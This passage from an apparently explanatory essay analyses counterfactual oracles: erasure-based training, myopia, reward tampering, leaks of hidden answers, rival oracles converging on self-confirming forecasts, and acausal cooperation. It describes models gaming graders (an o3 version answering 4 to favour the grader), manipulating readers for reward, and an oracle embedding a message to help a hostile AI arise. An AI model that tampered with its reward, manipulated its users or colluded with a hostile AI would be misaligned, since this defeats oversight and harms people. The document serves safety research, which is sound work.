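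Another option is to ask about worlds in which people read the answer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use training questions about how likely an event would be if the system gave *q* as its answer, for various values of *q*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, likewise treat the published answer as set from outside, so each such question has a single correct answer and the predictor doesn't have to find one that confirms itself. Heitzig attributes the assumption of a deleted answer partly to Fornasiere and colleagues, but Heitzig's objection doesn't apply to questions that assume the answer is read. Someone still has to choose which *q* to publish, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers for every *q* is an open problem. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of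 values instead of one.

Predictions of research mostly avoid the problem. If the oracle correctly predicts a proof or a good criticism of a safety plan, researchers can use it even though nobody will now write it independently, because reading an argument doesn't change whether it is sound. A predicted article about next month's share prices is less dependable, since traders who read it may move the prices.

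## Training the oracle: what the grading guarantees and what it does not

Armstrong and O'Rourke define a reward and assume that the oracle acts to get as much of it as possible in the current episode. Nobody knows how to write such a motive directly into a neural network. Engineers adjust a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it scores well on a large set of examples, and then they have to find out what kind of system they have made. Even if a design gives an ideal oracle no reason to manipulate anyone, an oracle trained under that design could still be manipulative.

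### Erasure as a way of choosing training examples

In supervised learning, a system answers a question, and a program compares the answer with a label, the correct answer recorded separately. The program then adjusts the system's parameters to reduce the difference. In Dai's version of the counterfactual oracle, the erased rounds are the training examples, and the outcome recorded for each round is its label.

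The labels must meet the no-influence condition, so people producing a label may read the question but not the oracle's answer. The oracle keeps learning while people use it so that it can adjust when the world changes.

Engineers more often train a system on labelled data collected before it is put to use. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which sets out Christiano's view, describes two common problems with this procedure. The data become less relevant as the world changes, and they may contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Labelling a random sample of the cases that arise in use addresses both problems.

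### What the random draw guarantees

Because the oracle can't predict the draw, any feature of its answers is as likely in erased rounds as in read ones. If 2% of the answers that people read are wildly overconfident, about 2% of the erased answers will be too, and the grader will penalise them. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee of no noticeable difference between training and use, so an oracle that behaves well in training must also behave well in use.

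Christiano thinks the full procedure is excessive for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to choose their examples. He values it because it shows that a very robust solution exists and requires fairly few resources, so accidental patterns in the data are unlikely to rule out supervised learning as a way of controlling very powerful systems.

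The guarantee applies to how the oracle answers. It doesn't make the answers accurate once people have read them, as the 26-company market showed. It also applies to averages, which matters when failures are rare. With an erasure rate *p*, the expected number of bad answers that people read before the grader scores one is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 99 at a rate of 1%. If a single bad answer would cause a disaster, there is a 99% chance at that rate that somebody reads it. A clean record offers limited reassurance too, because an oracle that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 graded rounds without a failure.

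The oracle can also do harm before it has learned enough. Dai warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way", while it adjusts to a change in the world. This adjustment can be slow. If people ask 100 questions a day about prices three months ahead, and the erasure rate is 1%, then after a sudden change in the market the oracle will answer about 9,000 questions before the first relevant grade arrives. After that, it will receive about one grade a day.

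Some forecasts are never graded against outcomes. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026) imagines an AI model whose trainers could wait only about a month for outcomes, so they graded its longer-range forecasts immediately, by how good the reasoning looked. The model's one-month forecasts are excellent, but its forecast of an election three months away is persuasive and wrong.

### Could the oracle tamper with its grade?

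Dai at first thought that an automatic grader made cheating impossible, because the oracle would have nobody to deceive. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Training reduces whatever number that machine produces, which may not be the number its designers intended. Turner argued that making the machine hard to hack has the same weakness as boxing, because people would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask more generally whether sufficiently capable systems will always find ways to bypass their intended objectives by shortcutting the reward signal.

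Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller when the grader only stores an answer and compares it with an independent label. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimise for tampering.

If the oracle answers *o* and the recorded outcome is *F*, the squared-error loss is (*o* − *F*)². The training program calculates how the loss would change if *o* changed slightly and *F* stayed the same. That slope is 2(*o* − *F*), so training moves the answer toward *F*. Because the program treats *F* as a fixed number, the calculation has no term for any effect the answer had on the event or on the machine that recorded it.

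This matters even when people read the forecasts that the grader scores. In the earlier newspaper example, publishing a forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run makes the chance exactly 90%. The average slope that the training program computes there is zero, so training does not change the forecast. For an oracle that took its influence into account, raising the forecast would lower the expected loss, with a slope of about −0.51.

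Christiano therefore doubts that erasures are necessary. In the discussion under *Contest*, he says that training on all the data would settle on a self-confirming prediction, and asks why that would be bad. One possible answer, using the bank example, is that if training settles on a 90% chance of failure, the bank will probably fail, even though nothing in the training favoured failure.

Gradient descent may not teach an oracle to tamper, but it can't correct one that already does, because an oracle that set its loss to zero would also make the gradient zero, and training would stop changing it. Christiano accepts this and adds that the same is true of an oracle that interferes with its training in another way or copies itself to another machine. He regards the whole problem as one of inner alignment, which means getting training to produce a system whose goal matches the one it was trained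 on.

In reply, Dai worked out what that goal would have to be:

| What the trained oracle tries to do | If it could alter the grader | If it could alter the event |
|---|---|---|
| Make the grader output a small loss | It would | It would |
| Make its answer close to the real outcome | It would have no reason to | It would, to make its answer correct |
| Make its answer close to the real outcome, while treating that outcome as beyond its influence | It would have no reason to | It would have no reason to |

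All three oracles give the same answers until one of them gets a chance to interfere, so their training scores are identical. Dai first hoped for the oracle in the middle row, then realised that it too might try to leave its box. Designers want the one in the bottom row, but Dai called it "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure that training could produce it.

Other training methods could reward tampering directly. Christiano also considers a system that learns by trial and error which reasoning steps to take. This method makes a step more likely whenever the loss that follows is lower than expected, even if the loss was low because the step led to tampering. For tampering to be reinforced this way, the system would have to take such a step at least once.

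### Incentives and selection

Christiano concludes in *Contest* that arguments for an oracle's safety should be based on selection, showing that a model with the desired property exists and that training will find it. People often reason from incentives instead, arguing that the model won't manipulate anyone because manipulation doesn't increase the reward.

The algebra behind the counterfactual oracle is an argument from incentives. It proves that the honest answer has the highest expected reward, given the no-influence condition. Engineers also need to know that training produces a system that pursues this reward and nothing else before they can conclude that a trained oracle will be honest. Dai asked whether Christiano's point was an argument against the contest, since its rules told entrants to assume an oracle that cares only about the current episode. Christiano replied that he was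 objecting to reasoning from incentives, and that the objection was stronger when the incentives differ from what training would plausibly select.

Hubinger is more pessimistic. In the same discussion, he says that anyone who expects to train a counterfactual oracle is in trouble from the start, because most trained systems with goals of their own will care about more than the erased case. Tests on the training questions could hardly distinguish a system that values only its own rewards from one that values its copies' rewards just as much.

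Removing an incentive to cheat is still useful, because a model that does pursue its score then has nothing to gain by cheating, and trial-and-error training has one less way to reward cheating. But a model could cheat for some other reason.

### Myopia

A myopic oracle's only goal is its score in the current episode. *Two concepts of an episode* calls a goal "beyond episode" if it extends past the period to which the gradients are directly and causally sensitive. Engineers can decide where that period ends in training, but the trained system may still have goals that extend past it.

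One oracle might minimise its loss on the current question, while another minimises its total loss on every question it will ever answer. If answers never affect later questions, minimising the total means minimising each loss separately. The two oracles then give identical answers, so graders cannot distinguish them by scoring single episodes.

An oracle that maximises its total accuracy behaves differently from one that minimises its total inaccuracy once an answer can change what people ask next. Rubi and Johannes point out that the first has an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while the second has an incentive to get people to stop asking. Either might give a worse answer today to do so. A counterfactual oracle could do this too, by distorting its predictions of what would happen if nobody read its answer in order to influence the people who do read it.

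The random draw provides some protection, because the oracle doesn't know which distorted answers the grader will score. If it moves a probability 0.1 away from its honest estimate, its expected squared error rises by 0.01 whenever that answer is erased, so training discourages the change. Training on historical data can't provide this protection, because the records contain no cases in which the oracle's answer affected anything. But if the oracle distorts only one answer in 1,000, and the erasure rate is 1%, the grader will score an average of one distorted answer per 100,000 questions. An oracle that understood its training could also answer honestly until the training ended.

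Dai and Hubinger disagree about what training would produce by default. Dai expects some of the network's parameters to control how far ahead it looks. Sacrificing the current score for later ones raises the current loss, so gradient descent should keep adjusting those parameters until the oracle is fully myopic. Hubinger replies that current reinforcement learning trains systems to plan over many steps within an episode and relies on a strict boundary at the end. When one episode can affect the next, as in the real world, the simplest generalisation for a planner may be to keep planning past the boundary. Dai had in mind a forecaster that gives a single answer, with no steps to plan. That describes a simple oracle well, but not a system that does a long search before answering.

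Christiano says that most learning algorithms in current use are known to converge, at least roughly, on optimising the reward within each episode. But a method can look episodic without having this property. A commenter, Ofer, gives the example of a method that leaves the model unchanged if it succeeded in the latest episode and replaces all its parameters with random ones if it failed. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.003% chance of surviving 100 episodes, while one that arranges easy questions for itself and succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. The method therefore favours models that secure their own future success, even though each update depends only on the latest episode. Ofer withdrew an initial claim that the argument also applied to gradient descent, but still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms.

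Rubi and Johannes think it is at least plausible that many ways of training an oracle produce myopia by default, but know of no way to guarantee or test for it. One of them adds that no gradient pushes towards myopia. This is compatible with Dai's argument, because training penalises far-sighted answers, but not a far-sighted oracle that never gives one.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, addresses a similar question for near-future AI systems that pursue reward for its own sake. It gives a 55% chance that such a system cares only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it cares about later episodes and behaves well in training to protect that goal, and a 20% chance that it cares about later episodes but does not use this strategy. Text on the internet usually refers to an AI by its model name,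 so a model might come to count the rewards of all its copies as its own. Training works against this only when episodes interact in such a way that helping another copy lowers the reward for the current episode. The estimates are tentative and apply to systems that already pursue reward, which an oracle may not do.

### Which training methods look ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether training that is meant to be myopic produces myopic behaviour. In the first test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. If both normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an expected total loss of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for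 the second number reduces the total to about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the loss on the second number but removes the loss of 1 on the first. A myopic system would not do this, because the reduction comes a round later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Here the system plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Training uses only the current reward, so the system should always defect.

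Systems trained with ordinary gradient-based methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Systems trained this way often failed, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. The replacement step selects copies that are doing well now, some of them because of sacrifices they made earlier.

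Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, also failed in three of five runs. In those runs, the system cooperated about 80–90% of the time, even though the method did not look ahead. Cooperation looked better because the system usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any sacrifice it makes benefits another learner. This brought failures down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations. Context swapping didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training made the system accurate sooner but also changed users' interests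 more. The extra change appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60%, so a stronger system could fail a test that a weaker one passes.

These tiny systems from 2020 show that particular methods can defeat an intention to train myopically, but not how often this happens in large models. More recent work has tried to make myopic training useful for capable systems. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses MONA, a method that aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking by optimising each action for a person's judgement of whether it is generally good. For an oracle, MONA would bring back the human judge that outcome grading was meant to replace.

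### Many oracles fit the same training record

Myopia is one of several properties that training may leave undecided. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data and list the ways in which oracles with the same training loss could differ:

| Property | One possibility | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| World it predicts | Counterfactual: a world that its answer doesn't influence | Factual: the real world |
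| Awareness of its effects | Consequence-blind: it ignores every link between its answer and the world | Consequence-aware: it allows for those links when it chooses an answer |
| Episodes it cares about | Myopic: only the current one | Non-myopic: others too |
| When accuracy matters | Foresight: it wants the best expected score when it answers | Hindsight: it wants its answer to turn out right, and would help make it so |
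| Decisions it takes into account | Causal: only what its own answer brings about | Acausal: also what its answer implies about the choices of similar systems |

A counterfactual oracle can still be consequence-aware. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may pick an answer that will impress their real friends. Predicting a counterfactual world therefore makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it also makes the oracle consequence-blind.

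Engineers could aim for this by training the oracle to predict the counterfactual world while it still understands the real one, as erasure does, or by removing its knowledge that anyone will read its answers. Rubi and Johannes would prefer the second approach, because a system that doesn't know it can affect the world is easier to keep from doing harm. But that approach is much harder to carry out, since an oracle might work out that it exists from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

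Even if an oracle's objective covers only its current answer, that objective might be either to report its true estimate or to maximise its expected score. In ordinary training with a proper scoring rule, both objectives produce the same answers. The answers can differ when more than one prediction would be self-fulfilling. Suppose that announcing 80% makes the chance of an event 80%, and announcing 30% makes it 30%. Under squared error, the first has an expected loss of 0.16 and the second 0.21, so an oracle that maximises its score announces 80%. An oracle that reports its true estimate could announce either. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting, because both policies require estimating the probabilities, but maximising the score also requires a calculation that never improves the result in training.

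They conclude that the ideal oracle would be blind to all the effects of its answers, and that training is unlikely to produce one by default. Even a myopic oracle could be dangerous if it reasoned acausally, because it might treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do and cooperate with them.

### Testing what a trained model responds to

Engineers can now test some of a large model's motives by changing what it believes. Højmark and colleagues ask whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when the people it works for want something else. In one case, a model was asked for a random odd number, found a note indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

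Such cases are hard to count, because a model may not accept what a prompt says as true, or may act on a belief without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learns that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite style, while the second learns the reverse. They then compare how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the model favors the graders' style over the developer's by 50 percentage points.

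They applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader generally grew over the run, while results for comparisons without a grader stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one of these tests, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it.

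The method was tested on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after Redwood Research trained the model to exploit flaws in its grading. The difference rose from 33 to 86 points, as it should if the method works.

The experiment is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that pursues the grader's approval, as the oracle in the top row of Dai's table does. It doesn't test for myopia, because it can't distinguish a model whose final goal is approval from one that uses approval to protect a longer-term goal. It also concerns code and honesty rather than forecasts. Researchers could run a similar test on an oracle by teaching one copy that the grader's data feed has a certain error and another copy that it has the opposite error, then checking whether their forecasts follow the feed or the facts.

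### When a hostile party may control the grader

An oracle that optimizes for its recorded score has to predict who will record it. Dai worries that the oracle may predict that a hostile AI or government, even one that doesn't exist yet, will take control of its training signal, and may give answers that benefit this party at users' expense.

Suppose people ask an oracle whether a hostile AI will seize control of their computers this year, and the true chance is 20%. With an honest grader and squared error, the best answer is 20%, which has an expected loss of 0.16, while answering 0% has an expected loss of 0.20. Now suppose the hostile AI, once in control, will give a perfect score to any stored forecast of 0% and the worst possible score, a loss of 1, to any other. Answering 20% then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.232. Answering 0% has no loss, because the forecast is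 either correct or rewarded by the hostile AI, so the oracle tells its users that they are safe.

Erasure doesn't help here. The hostile AI gains nothing from a forecast that nobody read, but the oracle chooses its answer before it knows whether anyone will read it. Rewarding the oracle for reassuring forecasts that are erased therefore also teaches it to give reassuring forecasts to readers. This violates the no-influence condition, because the recorded result depends on the stored answer.

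Myopia helps only if the takeover comes after the episode has ended. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* lists the conditions a model would have to meet before a distant reward could sway it. It would have to realise that an outside party might control its reward, work out what that party wants, weigh the later reward against the immediate one, and care about rewards beyond the current episode. An oracle that waits a year for its grade doesn't need to meet the last condition, since the later reward arrives within its episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) observes that systems of this general kind often take few resources to satisfy, so an adversary might not have to offer much.

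An obvious response is to shorten the episodes, which Arun proposes doing by splitting a long forecast into a chain. For a November election, the model predicts in August what it will say in September, predicts in September what it will say in October, and in October forecasts the result. The trainers grade each prediction against the next one and the last against the election result. No prediction waits more than a month for its grade, and the model does best by forecasting the election accurately at every step. But if a hostile AI takes over in late October, the October model has an incentive to please it, and the earlier models are rewarded for predicting that distorted answer.

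Arun therefore recommends using the method mostly for events that will be settled well before any plausible takeover. For takeover itself, he suggests forecasting measurable early signs, such as the first failures of the systems that keep AI under control. These signs would have to appear early enough for the trainers to use the results while they still controlled the training. The gap between the signs and the takeover would also have to be at least as long as the period over which the model cares about its rewards. Otherwise, the hostile AI could still influence the last forecast in the chain.

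## How information about the answer leaks out

The counterfactual oracle's protection depends on the no-influence condition, which requires that after an erasure, the outcome has the same probabilities whatever the oracle answered. In the causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues drew, a leak would be an extra arrow from the hidden answer to the copy of the world that determines the reward. Locking the answer in a file doesn't always prevent such a leak. The condition concerns probabilities, so it can also fail if people read another oracle's answer that is nearly the same as the hidden one.

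Some leaks make the oracle describe a situation its users didn't ask about, and others distort the labels it learns from. The most serious leaks let someone read the oracle's answer before its reward is decided, so the oracle could influence its reward by persuading that reader.

### Asking a second oracle

Company 20 in the invented market makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast. If people read one, the profit is 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a fund asks one oracle about the company, learns that its answer was erased, and puts the same question to a second oracle. Call the two erasures *E*₁ and *E*₂, each with a probability of 1%. The second oracle's best answer is E(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = 6, the profit if nobody reads either forecast. But 99% of the time the fund does read that answer, and the profit rises to 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore

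E(*F* | *E*₁) = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 = 7.78.

The fund wanted to know what its profit would be without any forecast, which is 6. If the first oracle expects the fund to ask again, it answers 7.78 every time. An oracle that learns only from its record would make the same error, since the profits in its erased rounds average 7.78. With a third oracle in reserve, the first would answer 8.86, and with a fourth, 9.51. If the fund were willing to keep asking without limit, the answer would approach 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid.

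Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to be tempted anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. A fund whose profit forecast was erased could ask for revenue and cost forecasts and subtract. Operators can prevent this by keeping a register of open questions and putting related ones under a single random draw. The oracle's best answer depends on how often it predicts people will break the rule. If it predicts that the fund will break the rule after one erasure in ten, its best answer is 6.18.

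Hubinger's stricter rule for subquestions, which rewards an oracle only if every related answer is erased too, would work here in principle. But the answers would rarely all be erased together, and the oracle would be predicting the results of a fund that kept asking and got no answers. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the hidden answer with the output of a much simpler oracle. If the simple oracle always gives 5 for company 20, the profit after an erasure is 4.2 + 3 = 7.2, whatever the hidden answer was. The condition holds again, although the main oracle now predicts what happens when people read the simple forecast. Rubi and Johannes warn that the main oracle must have no control over the choice of replacement. The replacement must also satisfy the fund, or the fund will still look for a second opinion.

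### Other organisations' oracles

A fund can stop its own staff from asking twice, but it can't stop its rivals from asking their own oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own answer but people did see the other oracle's. The only pair of answers that neither oracle could improve its score by changing alone is a self-confirming one.

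The numbers for company 20 show how little protection remains. Suppose investors respond to the average of the forecasts they can see, and each lab erases 1% of its answers using its own random draw. When one answer is erased, investors almost always read the other, so each oracle's best answer satisfies

*o* = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*),

which gives *o* = 10.39. Without any erasures it would be 10.5. Both labs have followed the protocol exactly, and neither has leaked a stored answer.

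Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, offer a general way to separate a predictor's effect on itself from its effect on others. They study several learners that repeatedly retrain on data that their own models have changed. The effects go into a "reflexivity matrix", whose entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how strongly learner *j* can shift learner *i*'s best response. If investors always see both labs' forecasts, all four entries are 0.3. If each lab trains only on its own erased rounds, the matrix becomes roughly

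| | Effect of lab A's forecast | Effect of lab B's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| On lab A's best answer | 0 | 0.6 |
| On lab B's best answer | 0.6 | 0 |

Erasure has removed each lab's effect on itself, but investors now give all their attention to the other lab. The spectral radius, which measures how much a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run, is 0.6 for the matrices with and without erasure. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that retraining converges on a single stable result whenever this number is below 1, so in both cases the gap to that result shrinks by about 40% each round. Above 1 there is no such guarantee, and they construct cases in which learners with only local information keep accumulating losses over a limited period.

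The loop occurs only when influence runs in both directions. If only lab A publishes its forecasts, its oracle answers 6. Lab B's oracle answers about 7.8, which is a good forecast of what happens when people read lab A's forecast.

Real systems can have this problem without sharing code, because accurate forecasters often agree. They also tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure probably exaggerates their similarity. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three, so models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by comparing pairs of models on multiple-choice questions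 that both got wrong. On one dataset, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more similar errors.

A near copy's answer can also reach the world without anyone publishing it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes new forecasting services, which are usually frontier models such as ChatGPT or Claude with a program that guides their research. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the investing app Public now lets its users' AI agents trade on such events or use the market's prices as a signal for other investments. Even if one firm erased a forecast, an agent built on the same model could reach the same forecast and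 affect prices by trading on it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more familiar example, in which several navigation apps jointly shape commute times. An app that withheld its own advice would still record traffic shaped by its competitors.

There is little evidence on how strongly people react to such forecasts. Spiro compared human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions before ChatGPT's launch and a few months after it. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no further than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and few forecasters can have relied on AI so soon after the launch.

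The remedy is a shared random draw. The labs store their answers, and then a public source of random numbers picks the subjects on which every lab must erase its answers. Both oracles then answer 6, because nobody reads either forecast in the rounds that are graded. The labs would have to agree on which questions belong to the same subject, and every forecaster with a substantial audience would have to take part. A lab that broke the agreement during an erasure would have the only forecast available, which it could sell or trade on.

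Even a shared draw may not prevent leaks when predictors are very capable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that another model could work out what the hidden answer would have been, and people might read that model's output. It concludes that the predictor probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes likewise want the oracle to describe a world in which oracles cannot exist, but they don't know how to train it to do so, since no random draw can produce examples of such a world. Answers about that world would also be less useful, because they might contain good safety research but not good policies for delaying the release of a powerful AI.

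### Storage, timing and staff

The hidden answer can also get out when someone who has seen it acts on it, even if they never tell anyone. Suppose an engineer who maintains the store sees an erased forecast that a company will fail, and sells shares in it. Other investors notice the sale and follow. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes a real parallel, in which insiders' bets on a prediction market have exposed military information.

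The time an oracle takes can also hint at its answer if it takes longer on unusual cases and users hear about an erasure as soon as the oracle finishes. Operators can prevent this by announcing every erasure at a fixed time. To keep stored answers secret, they need a program that seals each answer on arrival, no spare copies in logs or backups, and a ban on trading by anyone with access.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that people should never see an erased answer, while Dai requires isolation only until the grader computes the score. Dai's rule is enough for an oracle that optimizes only for the current episode, provided the recorded outcome is final. Companies sometimes restate their profits, so the isolation should last until the grader can no longer revise the score. Publishing individual scores has almost the same effect as publishing the answers. If the profit was 8 and the squared-error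 score was −4, the forecast must have been 6 or 10.

The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids these problems because it has no hidden answers. But the oracle's model of the world must still include what rival forecasters publish, so parallel oracles remain a problem.

### A record kept by someone who saw the answer

Some outcomes depend on a person's judgement, such as whether a regulator has "seriously" restricted a drug. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 30%, but the employee who records the outcome has seen the oracle's hidden forecast *o* and leans slightly towards it. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then

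0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × *o*.

An honest forecast of 30% would still match the record on average. But under squared error, the oracle scores best by answering 27.5%, because a lower forecast makes "no" more likely and the record easier to predict. If the employee copied the forecast, the oracle could get a perfect score by answering 0%.

This leak corrupts the label even if the answer didn't affect the event. It also weakens the safety argument, because the oracle now has a reader whose opinion determines its score. Unlike tampering with the grader, it can happen without any machine malfunctioning. To address it, operators should name the outcome source before asking, as Armstrong and O'Rourke require, and choose one whose staff can't access the stored answers. For questions that need judgement, they should also write down the criteria in advance.

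### When a tenth of the erased rounds leak

A partial leak affects the label, the best answer and the safety argument by very different amounts. Suppose that people read the supposedly hidden answer in one erased round out of ten. With a baseline *b* and an answer *o*, the average label is

0.9*b* + 0.1 × (0.7*b* + 0.6*o*) = 0.97*b* + 0.06*o*.

For company 20, an honest answer of 6 produces an average label of 6.18. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of best answer for such cases. A performatively stable prediction here matches the average label it produces, while a performatively optimal one has the lowest loss when its effect on the label is included.

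The stable answer solves *o* = 0.97*b* + 0.06*o*, which gives 1.032*b*. To find the optimal answer under squared error, the oracle minimises

0.9(*o* − *b*)² + 0.1(0.4*o* − 0.7*b*)²,

which gives 1.013*b*. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general formula with *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives 1.102*b*, a much larger distortion. The *F*² that separates the two formulas matters once the answer leaks, because a higher forecast can then raise the outcome, and the general formula rewards the oracle for doing so.

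| Erased rounds that leak | Stable answer | Optimal answer, squared error | Optimal answer, *g*(*o*) = *o*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.02 | 6.01 | 6.05 |
| 10% | 6.19 | 6.08 | 6.61 |
| 50% | 7.29 | 6.62 | 12.75 |
| 100% | 10.5 | 10.5 | no upper limit |

With squared error, a 10% leak moves the forecast by only a few per cent, which most users would tolerate. The safety argument is much more sensitive to leaks. In the earlier example, release was worth 1,000 to the oracle and an honest answer at most 1. If a tenth of erased rounds leak, a manipulative message that works on one reader in 50 has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2 per erased round, which is more than an honest answer can earn. Changing the erasure rate doesn't help, because the oracle can earn either reward only in an erased round. The leak rate would have to be below 5% for honesty to have the higher expected reward.

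Operators would have trouble finding such a leak in their outcome data. They could store random decoy numbers in place of some erased answers, then check whether outcomes correlate with the decoys. A 10% leak would raise the average outcome by 0.06 for each unit added to a decoy. If the decoys vary as much as the outcomes normally do, the expected effect would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance after about 1,070 decoy rounds. At an erasure rate of 1%, that would take more than 100,000 questions, even if every erasure were used for the test.

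### Harm through answers that people are meant to read

Perfect secrecy protects only the rounds in which the answer is erased. In the other rounds, which a participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* calls "use" episodes, people can still receive a harmful answer even if no erased answer has ever leaked.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe their designs as "both safe and useful", which seems "wrong or misleading" to Dai. One of his concerns is that an oracle asked to predict what a researcher would write may be unable to model that person exactly, and might end up predicting a human-like agent with non-human values. A grader that measures how similar the texts are might hardly penalise the difference, since a dangerous change to one step of a long plan leaves most of the words the same. A badly trained oracle could also pursue goals unrelated to its score.

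Someone has to check the answers before people act on them, but this review must come after the random draw and cover only the answers that people are going to read. A reviewer who screens every answer before the draw also reads the ones that will be erased, and can then leak information about them.

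## When several oracles or a future AI can cooperate

An agent that can predict a hidden forecast can act on it without seeing it, unlike an insider who trades on it. If oracles can work out one another's answers, or a later AI can look them up, these systems may help each other at people's expense without exchanging a message. The discussion of this problem in 2019 relied on three ideas from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals.

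### Choosing for copies and for worlds that didn't happen

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act that would cause the best outcome, and treats everything its act can't affect as fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent instead choose the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. An agent that follows this theory assumes that its choice also determines what the same procedure outputs elsewhere, including in an exact copy of the agent or an accurate prediction of it.

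Suppose an agent and its exact copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The causal agent defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever its copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. The functional agent expects its copy to reach the same conclusion it does, so it cooperates, and each gets $1,000,000.

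The third idea is a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A causal agent keeps the $100, while a functional agent accepts the loss because the same policy would have earned it $10,000 if the coin had landed heads.

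### A reward from an AI that doesn't exist yet

The random draw that decides whether to erase an oracle's answer resembles Nesov's coin. In 2019, cousin_it, a participant in Armstrong's contest, pointed out what a hostile AI could do with it.

Suppose a counterfactual oracle predicts a price twelve months ahead, and a hostile AI will emerge after six months even if every oracle is honest. When the draw hides the oracle's answer from people, this AI takes control of the world, including the price and the grader, before the grade is due. It then reads the stored answer and ensures the oracle gets a perfect score if the answer contains a message that would have led people to build the AI early. The message has no effect in that case because nobody reads it in time. But the oracle has to choose its answer before the draw, and 99% of the time people will read that answer, including the message.

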